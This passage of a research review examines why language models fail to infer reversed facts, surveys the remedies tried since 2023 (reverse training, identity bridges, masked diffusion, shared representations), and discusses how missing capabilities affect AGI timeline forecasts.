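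The method needs at least some fine-tuned models to succeed, so that there is a jump in performance to extrapolate from. On reversal none succeeded, even though the fine-tuning data that Berglund and colleagues used included some facts in both orders. This suggests that two-way inference was more than slightly out of reach for the GPT-3 models, though a much larger fine-tuning set might have changed the result.

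### Predicting from public models

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 that were already public. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so each model's scores can be summarised by a few numbers that measure its general abilities. Because model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these abilities, Ruan plots performance on a new task against the abilities instead of against model size. Ruan reports that several supposedly emergent abilities then follow a smooth S-curve that can be predicted from small models, and that GPT-4's performance as an agent could be predicted from simpler tests.

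This is good evidence for the gradualists, at least about abilities that vary together. It is less useful for an ability on which every public model performs at chance, such as two-way inference in 2023, because many different S-curves start with the same flat stretch.

Later work suggests caution about all such extrapolation. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental setup can alter the relationship between loss and performance so much that the original formula no longer fits. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others there is no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to make the predictions instead of using a fixed formula, but still describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as unsolved. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026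 in which researchers predicted a jump in a frontier-sized model before it happened. AI companies could run such tests privately, since they have the snapshots and the training data.

### Abilities without a test

All of these methods start with an ability that someone has already named. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, predictions from public models need scores on it, and a progress measure needs a known mechanism. None of them can forecast an ability that has no test. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody chose most of the tasks that language models can do from a prompt, and that we probably don't know all of them.

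Sometimes even having a test isn't enough to foresee an ability, because the ability depends on a technique that nobody has tried. One example is asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Wei and colleagues report that on maths word problems this did no better than asking for the answer directly until models reached about 100 billion parameters. A forecaster who tracked small models' scores on those problems in 2020 would have been measuring performance without the technique, and trying it on those models would have made it look useless.

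## What has reduced the reversal curse since 2023

Researchers have had a clear test of two-way inference since 2023. They have run it, or a similar test, on larger models, models that think before answering, and models with different training text, objectives or architectures. The results make it possible to compare the three routes on a single ability.

A model can answer a reversed question correctly for at least four reasons. Its training data may have stated the fact in that order. It may generate several names and check each one. Training may have given it a second record that leads from B to A. Or it may have one record that serves both directions, which is what people usually have in mind when they expect AGI to learn "B is A" from "A is B". The answer looks the same in all four cases, so a better score on reversed questions doesn't by itself show that a model uses one record for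 both directions.

### Scale and thinking

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, testing whether a model had stored each fact separately from whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the answer and checked whether it could supply the answer. They then asked about the fact without that text. Direct questions asked for the name that Wikipedia gives second ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and reverse questions asked for the name that comes first ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

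GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and all but one of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

The gap also disappeared in multiple choice. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the two-way association and merely fail to recall it. But a model that stored the fact in only one direction could produce the same result. A multiple-choice question puts the name "Oasis" in the context, so the model can check the fact in its original direction by recalling where each listed band first played.

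Thinking may work in a similar way, since a model can list likely bands and test them one by one. Calderon and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that thinking helps the model find a fact it has already stored. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Both explanations fit these figures, because checking a candidate also requires a stored fact. The explanations differ for obscure people, because a model can list bands from the right city and decade but can't check a private individual's name if it never generates that name.

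Increasing model size mainly improved storage. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of facts the model failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, and a growing share of the remaining errors were failures of recall. Scale may still improve recall, because larger models also store more obscure facts, which are harder to recall. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of its stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. The average recall rate could therefore stay flat even if every fact became easier to recall.

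None of these results test whether a model can infer "B is A" from "A is B". Wikipedia may name Oasis before the Boardwalk, but a history of the club probably does the opposite, and GPT-5 has very likely read both. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. A model that cannot infer the reverse could therefore score 74% if its training text stated most of the facts in both orders. Comparing GPT-5's 74% with the 33% that GPT-4 scored on celebrities' parents in 2023 is also not a valid measure of progress, because the questions and the method of choosing them were different.

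### Recent models on facts in one order

To test inference, researchers have to control which order of a fact a model is trained on. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) did this with several recent models in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. One was Qwen 3.5, a left-to-right model with 4 billion parameters, designed for reasoning. After being fine-tuned on parent-child pairs in one order, Qwen 3.5 correctly answered at least 99% of questions in that order and at most 3% in reverse. On invented people and their descriptions, it scored 0% in reverse. Two older left-to-right models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did slightly better in reverse but never exceeded 16%.

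These scores provide little evidence about whether thinking helps, because the researchers limited each answer to 32 tokens, too few for Qwen 3.5 to reason. The models are also small, and a frontier model might do better, although GPT-3 failed the same kind of test despite being more than twenty times the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

Both sets of results fit the less encouraging version of gradual improvement, in which models must learn each reversed fact separately. When the data contains a fact in only one order, small models from 2026 fail about as badly as GPT-3 did. Gradual improvement has probably made the curse affect users less often, but there is no good evidence that it has enabled models to infer one order from the other.

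### Changing the training text

The most direct remedy is to train models on text in both orders. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues did this with reverse training, which uses each text twice, once as written and once backwards with names kept intact. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" also appears as, roughly, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". The second version makes no sense as English, but it trains the model to predict Tom Cruise after his mother's name. The method greatly improves reversed answers, and nobody has to find text that states the facts in reverse. The model still learns each direction from text that contains it, so this doesn't test whether it can infer one from the other.

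In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues proposed having the model make the inferences itself, since language models can easily reverse a statement in their context. The model reads a training document, writes down what follows from it, and then trains on both the document and its inferences. If the document states that Daphne Barrington directed a film, the model can write that the film's director was Daphne Barrington, and training puts both statements in its weights.

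This comes close to what Gao described when he wrote about telling an AGI that A is B. A company could give such a system one sentence, and the system could later answer in either direction without anyone having written the reverse. But the inference happens before the weights change, so the system has to predict which conclusions it will need. A document about ten people contains 45 pairs of people, each of which someone might ask about in either direction, and reversal is only one of many possible inferences. A person who reads the document can wait to draw most of them until a question comes up.

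### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the reversal curse without training on reversed text, partly because they think such large changes to training can harm a model in other ways. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented marriages, each stated in one order, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". When trained on these facts alone, the model correctly answered almost none of the reversed questions. Adding sentences that connect each person to themselves raised this to about 50%.

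It seems odd that "Alice is Alice" could help, since it contains no information about Bob. The explanation lies in which solution training prefers when several fit the data. Ma and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer whose knowledge sits in a grid of weights, one for each pair of input and output. They prove that, under their assumptions, training moves towards the grid with the smallest nuclear norm. This is a measure of a grid's size that tends to be lower when its rows repeat the same pattern. For a grid with two rows and two columns,

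nuclear norm = √(sum of the squared weights + 2 × |pq − rs|)

where p and q are the weights on one diagonal, and r and s are those on the other.

A simplified example with only Alice and Bob shows the effect. Suppose every connection in the training data must have a weight of 1. Let x be the weight from Bob to Alice, a connection that is not in the data. If the data contains only the marriage, the weight from Alice to Bob is 1, and the weights from Alice to herself and from Bob to himself can both be 0. Adding the identity sentences requires those two weights to be 1 as well.

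| Weight from Bob to Alice (x) | Norm with the marriage only | Norm with identity sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the middle column, any connection from Bob to Alice makes the grid larger, so training leaves it at zero. In the last column, the grid is smallest when x is 1. Three of the four weights are already 1, and setting the fourth to 1 makes both rows the same, so a single pattern describes the whole grid. Training favors simple solutions, so it produces the reversed fact.

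Weight decay favours a two-way record of a fact stated in only one order, but only when training also includes the identity sentences. As the theory would predict, accuracy in the experiments depended on the amount of weight decay. It rose from 12% at a setting of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45.

The method needed much more careful setup in the real language model than in the theory. Sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all. Ma and colleagues had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", add "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeat each marriage six times. The longer sentence contains a hint, because replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" gives the reversed fact. The model still has to make that substitution itself, so this is better evidence of inference than training on reversed text would be. But someone has to write a suitable sentence for every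 fact, which requires knowing in advance that "husband" and "wife" are inverses.

The same sentence also taught the model to copy the name after "wife of", so it named Bob as Bob's own wife. Accuracy fell as names got longer, from close to 100% when each name was a one-token number to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's failure with two-token names. It also limits the method's practical value, because most full names are at least two tokens long.

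### Filling in hidden words

A larger change is to stop predicting text from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and it writes by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. Kitouni and colleagues showed that a similar objective removed the curse in small models. In 2025, Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, which made it possible to test the idea at a more realistic size.

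Jeon and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream, a similar model with 7 billion parameters, with the three left-to-right models. On T-REx, a dataset of entities, relations and descriptions, they fine-tuned every model on one order and obtained these scores:

| Model | Original training method | Trained direction | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Filling in hidden tokens | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Left to right, then filling in | 83.0% | 35.0% |
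| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 100% | 0.0% |

The models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But the gap is very large, and it appears even in one-layer models that Jeon and colleagues trained from scratch on the same artificial sequences. When tested in reverse, the masked model scored between 34% and 56%, while the left-to-right model scored zero.

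Jeon and colleagues point out that the usual explanation, that hiding A in "A is B" forces the model to predict A from B, is incomplete. When training hides the first word of "Power is Knowledge", the model learns to predict "Power" from a word two places to its right. The reversed question hides the last word of "Knowledge is Power", so the clue is two places to the left. The training objective doesn't guarantee that a model that can solve the first problem can solve the second.

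Their answer is that the two problems use the same stored weight. In a one-layer model,

contribution of B to the score for A = (attention to B) × (stored weight from B to A)

In most modern transformers, word order affects how much attention the model gives a token, but not what the token contributes once the model attends to it. Training on a fact in one order can therefore also improve the reversed answer, though by less. Suppose training raises the stored weight from "Knowledge" to "Power" from 0 to 6, in a vocabulary of 100 words where every other score is zero. If the model gives "Knowledge" 80% of its attention in the trained order, the score for "Power" is 4.8 and its probability rises from 1% to 55%. If "Knowledge" gets only 50% of the attention in the new order, the score is 3 and the probability rises to 17%.

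Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only how the one-layer model represents word order. One method mixes each token's position into the token's own representation, so what the token contributes depends on its position. With ten-token sequences, the model using this method scored 98.3% in the trained order but 11.5% in reverse. The reverse score was 43.1% with RoPE, a common method in which position affects only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty to the attention scores. This is good evidence for the explanation in small models. In LLaDA and Dream, they found several signs the explanation predicts, such as similar attention in both orders, but they didn't show that the same mechanism accounts for most of the improvement.

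A masked model keeps two separate records of the fact, although Jeon and colleagues call this shared storage. It uses one weight to predict "Power" from "Knowledge", in either word order. It uses a different weight to predict "Knowledge" from "Power", and learns that weight separately, when training hides "Knowledge". A masked model can answer in both directions because it trains both weights, while a left-to-right model trains only one.

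*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that masked diffusion models also still suffer from the reversal curse, and identifies three causes: training breaks up entity names, the data favours one direction, and the data lacks some relations between entities. Names get broken up because training hides tokens at random. If it hides "Pfeiffer" but leaves "Mary Lee" visible, the model can complete the name without using the fact about her.

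The longer the names, the less often training hides all of A while leaving all of B visible. If the share of hidden tokens in each example is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, this happens in one example in 6 when each name has one token, one in 30 when each has two, and one in 140 when each has three. A model can still learn something from partly hidden names, but it gets far less practice at producing all of A from B, as a reversed question requires. He et al. report that training with more attention to whole entities, on more balanced data, effectively reduces the failures.

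### Giving each concept one representation

The methods so far change what a model is trained on. Wang and Sun instead changed how a model represents people and things, because their ordinary transformers could reverse facts when each person or thing was a single symbol, but not when it had a two-token name. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of a score that is 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. With single symbols, the ordinary transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, whether they had one layer or 18.

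To make reversal work with names too, Wang and Sun built a model around a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed for predicting summaries instead of raw detail. The lower layers turn each name into a representation of the person, and the upper layers try to predict the representation of the answer. During training, the model has to match its prediction to the right person among those in the same batch. The model now uses the same representation of Mary Stone when it reads her name and when it predicts her as the answer, which removes the split between reading and predicting that Wang and Sun blame for the curse.

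The design worked, but less well as the network got deeper. The score fell from 0.86 with one layer for reading names and one for prediction to 0.23 with three for reading names and 18 for prediction. Wang and Sun attribute the decline to entanglement, the interference between people whose names share tokens. They reduced the entanglement with memory layers, which give each name something close to its own slot, and the scores rose considerably. Adding memory layers to an ordinary transformer didn't help, so the shared representation seems to be necessary.

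Wang and Sun do not claim this is a general solution. They had to know where in the network each concept would appear. The memory layers also treat every name as referring to a different thing, so a model with them would have trouble learning that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Tom Cruise's mother" are the same person. A real language model would have to find its own concepts, including many less clearly defined than people.

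A working solution may be useful beyond trivia. A model that can reverse facts can learn "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", store the value of Z as it learns, and then use it to work out further values. Wang and Sun trained their design on problems with thousands of such facts. It outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their context and plenty of time to reason. Both are 2025 models, so newer ones might narrow the gap, but the result suggests that well-organised knowledge in the weights sometimes lets a model solve problems that are out of reach for long reasoning over a context.

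Another architecture may also reduce the reversal curse, though the evidence is weaker. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes a small transformer that compresses each sentence into a single list of numbers and uses those lists when writing later sentences. On statements about fathers and sons, the probability it gave to the reversed version rose substantially faster than in a comparable GPT-2 model. However, a higher probability doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the models had at most about 85 million parameters.

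### Whether the learning was sudden

If two-way inference can arrive in a phase change, Wang and Sun's experiment with single symbols is the most likely place to have seen one. Their models learned a general rule through ordinary next-token training over three million steps. Wang and Sun tested the models every 50,000 steps but report only the best score from each run, so steady improvement would look the same in their results as a jump from zero to 0.9 at step two million. Plotting the 60 or so scores from each run would probably settle the question for these models.

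Other experiments show that learning was fairly steady. As Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on facts in one order, the probability of the right reversed answer rose steadily. The 1-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained began copying names within a few steps and had largely stopped within 200, while its accuracy on reversed questions kept rising towards 50%.

This is only weak evidence against a phase change, because both models had finished pretraining and the researchers had changed the training in a way that made reversal easier to learn. People who expect a phase change think a large model could suddenly learn reversal during ordinary pretraining. Wang and Sun's success with single symbols makes that more plausible, but nobody has reported such a jump in a model trained on ordinary text.

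### Correct answers from separate records

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when a new training objective lets it answer reversed questions correctly. The paper compares two approaches. The first uses BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words. The second keeps Gemma 3 4B as a left-to-right model but changes its training text, so that each example contains a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence. When Gemma predicts A at the start of the complete sentence, it can use B from the earlier version, where A was hidden.

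In every dataset, the training data contained some facts in both orders, so the models could learn that relations can be reversed. The researchers tested the models on other facts that appeared in only one order. They then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the name that a reversed question asks for.

| Dataset | BERT | Gemma with hidden words | Either method, never hiding A |
|---|---|---|---|
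| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the simple facts, the researchers trained new models from scratch instead of using BERT and Gemma. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero throughout.

The last column matters most. Although both methods let the model use text on both sides of a gap, the models answered "B is A" only if training had made them predict A. They had therefore practised something very close to the test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they learned a two-way fact from a one-way statement.

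The identity bridge is a partial exception. Its sentences also make the model predict Alice, but from a description of her, never from Bob's name. If that result holds in larger models, a model would still have to practise producing A, but perhaps not from B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked directly for a unified record by comparing a model's internal activity when it predicted B from A with its activity when it predicted A from B. If one record served both directions, the two patterns should have been more alike than those of unrelated facts, or at least connected by a consistent transformation. They found neither. The patterns stayed far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and certain other facts.

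This part of the evidence is weaker than the scores. The two patterns come from moments when the model is about to produce different names, so they would differ somewhat even if both drew on one record. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, so it may have missed a more complicated one between the two directions.

Editing a fact is a better test of whether a model stores it only once. If a model has one record of a marriage, rewriting it should change the answers to both "Who is Tom Smith's wife?" and "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) describes attempts to edit masked diffusion models with methods developed for left-to-right models. The edits changed the answer to the original question but not to the reversed one. The paper also traces how LLaDA looks up a fact,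 and finds that the first layer combines the wording of the relation with whichever name is visible. The result depends on which name the question contains, so the model starts a different lookup for each direction.

Even in models that largely avoid the reversal curse, such as LLaDA and Dream, the two directions of a fact seem to need separate corrections. An editing method that writes a separate value for each direction raised accuracy on reversed questions about edited facts from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

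For correct answers, the evidence favours algorithmic innovation over the other two routes. On facts that appear in only one order, large improvements came from new training text, a new objective or a new architecture, and comparisons between old and new methods support this. Most of these innovations are modest. BERT dates from 2018, and the identity bridge adds only a few sentences per fact. A developer who wanted a commercial model to answer reversed questions could probably achieve most of that with existing methods, and users might notice only another gradual improvement.

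If the missing capability is a unified record, it is less clear whether a new algorithm is needed. Wang and Sun's JEPA-style model is the most promising candidate because it uses the same representation of a person for reading and predicting, but a shared representation of Mary Stone doesn't guarantee a unified record of her marriage. Researchers could check by teaching the model that Tom Smith has remarried, without mentioning Mary Stone, and then asking who her husband is. A model with a unified record should no longer name Tom Smith.

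## What missing capabilities do to forecasts

A forecaster in 2023 could have expected larger models to bring two-way inference, or estimated the chance each year that someone would find a method for it. The second approach would have worked better, because new methods have reduced the reversal curse far more than scale has. Each of the three routes calls for a different kind of forecast, and the choice of forecast can move a predicted date for AGI by decades.

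If capabilities arrive gradually, a forecaster can extend a trend until it reaches the level AGI requires. This method assumes the remaining gaps will close as fast as earlier ones did, and it needs a score that has begun to rise. If a benchmark score rose from 0% to 1% in five years, a straight-line forecast would have it reach 100% after another 495 years.

The trend before a phase change doesn't show when it will happen. If the jump depends on scale, its date depends on how fast companies scale up. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a jump at 100 times today's compute is 3.3 years away, and one at 10,000 times is 6.5 years away. A forecaster can't tell from flat scores which it will be, so they have to spread the probability over many dates and push them all later if spending slows.

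An algorithmic innovation is better modelled as a chance per year. If λ is the yearly rate,

chance of arrival within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

With λ at 0.2, the average wait is five years and the chance of a discovery in any single year is 18%. After five years without success, the chance for the next year is still 18%, because the model assumes that the time already spent waiting doesn't affect it.

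### One missing capability or several

Suppose AGI needs n capabilities that current systems lack, and each arrives independently at a rate of 0.2 a year. The chance that all of them arrive within five years is (1 − e^(−1))^n. The rate is invented, and the table only illustrates how this chance falls as n grows.

| Missing capabilities | All within 5 years | All within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
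| 1 | 63% | 86% | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 25% | 65% | 7.9 years |
| 5 | 10% | 48% | 10.2 years |
| 10 | 1% | 23% | 13.5 years |

The number of missing capabilities matters most for short-term forecasts. Going from one to five cuts the chance of AGI within five years by a factor of six but only triples the median wait. Two people who disagree about whether AGI could arrive by 2031 may therefore disagree mostly about how many capabilities are missing.

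Nobody knows how many capabilities are missing, and this uncertainty raises the chance that AGI arrives soon. Someone who considers one, three and five equally likely should put the chance of AGI within five years at 33%, compared with 25% if they were sure that three were missing. Most of that 33% comes from the possibility that only one is missing.

The results also depend heavily on whether the missing capabilities arrive independently. A single method that let models store new information in their weights in a flexible form might supply continual learning, lasting memory, two-way inference and the ability to combine stored facts. If one such discovery would supply all five missing capabilities, the chance of getting them within five years is back to 63%. A forecaster who gives that possibility a 50% chance gets 37%, halfway between 63% and the 10% for independent capabilities. Counting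 the discoveries that AGI needs is therefore more useful than counting the items on a critic's list.

Researchers might also be unable to make progress on one capability until they have the one before it. In that case, the chance that all of them arrive within five years is 8% for three capabilities and 0.4% for five.

Faster research raises the chance that all the missing capabilities arrive within five years. Doubling every rate has the same effect as allowing ten years at the old rates, so the chance rises from 63% to 86% if one capability is missing, and from 10% to 48% if five are. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate could therefore greatly change the forecast of someone who thinks many capabilities are missing. But METR measured progress on abilities that models already have to some degree, and nobody knows whether the missing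 ones are arriving faster too.

### How many are left

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, debated how many capabilities AI still lacks in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast from March 2025. Barnett described an argument he found vague but fairly convincing. AI became capable at game playing in the late 2010s, at language in the early 2020s, and at mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such domains remain, extrapolating this pattern puts AGI 10 to 15 years away.

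Erdil replied that training compute had grown about a billionfold over the same period, and that companies can't keep this up beyond the end of the decade. Barnett conceded that this was a very good point, then asked whether agency, the ability to carry out plans in changing circumstances, might be enough by itself to make AI enormously valuable. Erdil agreed that a breakthrough as big as the one in mathematics would probably come before 2030, but guessed that it would be in something other than agency, such as long contexts or combining images with text.

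Erdil also expects more gaps than people can currently name. Yann LeCun used to pose common-sense questions about what happens when someone moves an object resting on another. Models learned to answer them, but the economy didn't transform, so the lack of that ability can't have been the main obstacle. Erdil thinks people notice some gaps only after AI has closed others, and that someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two were left.

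One of Erdil's examples is a puzzle with numbered files, one of which contains a password. If a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too, and opening a file costs money. The password has to be in the last file, since otherwise the files after it would break the rule. Reasoning models of the time opened files at random until they found the password. This task doesn't need a long memory, so Erdil sees the failure as separate from models' trouble with long conversations.

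Barnett was more impressed by how quickly models overcome such failures. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they went from slightly better than guessing to better than graduate students within about a year. He also argued that AI's small economic effect so far might be misleading, because a system may need several abilities before it can do a whole job. Erdil accepted this argument. If it is right, adding the last missing capability could have a much larger effect than adding the ones before it.

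Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed the compute argument a month later in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel. They had by then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one major capability about every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of compute. He thought there might be only three or four orders of magnitude left before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. He suggested that systems might still need agency, full multimodal understanding and coherence over long periods.

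If each missing capability takes three years, three of them would take nine. If each takes three orders of magnitude more compute, three would need nine orders, more than twice what Besiroglu thought was left. Even if compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, that would take about 15 years. Erdil estimated that a system able to do everything a remote worker can would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier.

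Patel objected that the latest capability, reasoning, took only a small fraction of a model's total compute to train. Besiroglu answered that it looks easy only because companies had already built what it depends on, including models trained on trillions of tokens and the hardware to run them. In 2015 the same project would have seemed impossible. He expects agency to look simple in hindsight too, after years of supporting work. Patel thought language models might already be the base that everything else needs. Erdil pointed out that people could have thought the same about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose methods didn't transfer well to mathematics.

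Besiroglu's rate is based on very few examples, and counting language and reasoning as one capability would make it slower. Compute and time also increased together, so the history can't show which mattered. The work on two-way inference suggests that some missing capabilities need little extra compute, because researchers found the main remedies using small models. The transformer is better evidence for Besiroglu's view, since its advantage over older networks was far larger at scale.

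Some later evidence favours Barnett. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model could finish a video game released after its training, without tutorials. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 partly meets that test, though commercial games take far longer to finish. Coding agents have also improved faster than one would expect if agency were still a long way off. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster found by early March that her January estimate for software tasks was clearly too conservative. She also thought AI had disproved her prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although this was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

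### Starting from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, is pessimistic compared with many AI researchers, but he thinks most economists underestimate AI because they start from what it can do now. He points out that a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which were prominent by 2025. He expects the next decade to bring changes just as large.

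Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he starts from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists and puts an upper limit on the resources it requires. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. AI developers can already match both figures, and for most tasks they have as much training data as a person sees. Erdil concludes that what developers lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

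Evolution found that algorithm, and Erdil uses physical limits to estimate that its search took far less than 10^45 operations of useful computation. He assumes that AI developers have so far spent between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total, and that the amount they will need is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between there and 10^45. If total spending grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three more orders:

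chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Starting from 10^26 gives 16%. Erdil halves his 20% in case the model is wrong, which leaves 10%. He considers this too low, because developers can use a worse algorithm and make up for it with more training.

This method doesn't require a list of missing capabilities, so overlooking one can't make the forecast wrong. It effectively attributes them all to one cause, the lack of a good enough algorithm. But the result depends on spreading the probability evenly over 15 orders of magnitude, and nothing about AI research shows this is right. If human researchers search much more cleverly than evolution, most of the probability belongs near the start of the range.

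The brain also gives a rough guide to which abilities will come last. Erdil expects the hardest tasks for AI to be those that evolution has had longest to optimise, such as seeing, moving and acting sensibly in a changing environment. Nearly everyone can do these things, so people rarely find them impressive. In chess, by contrast, computers needed about 100,000 times more computation to match the world champion than to match a club player. Erdil takes this wide range of human skill as a sign that evolution never optimised people for chess.

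### The AI Futures Project's model

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group forecasts several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
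- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the three to AGI.

AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

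The original model extrapolated METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up its software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

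uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra uplift must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date around May 2028. Either a doubling time of ten months or a starting uplift of 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, would move the date to early 2030.

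The full model represents missing capabilities through differences in how hard coding tasks are. One setting determines whether AI becomes able to do all the tasks at about the same time or whether there is a long tail of tasks it can do only much later. The forecasters rule out a permanent gap because they think it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. They have to choose the length of the tail without having seen the tasks at the end of it.

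The forecasters then adjust the results by hand, and they disagree about how to allow for unknown gaps. Lifland moves his forecast later to account for model limitations he can't identify. He did the same with the earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. He preferred 2030, and now thinks that date looks more accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He thought honesty and sound judgement, which he calls "epistemics and alignment", might improve more slowly than technical skill and hold back progress. Kokotajlo made no such allowance. He became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates, and moved his forecast one month earlier.

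The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it looks, because they all extend trends in abilities that engineers already use and customers already pay for. If coding at the highest level required something that contributes to none of these trends, all three methods would give a date that was too early.

The largest change came in November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's report that AI had sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows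 AI development.

They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress, without further acceleration, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs give late 2027. The group also selected the simulations from its August model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and half of those reached the milestone by February 2027.

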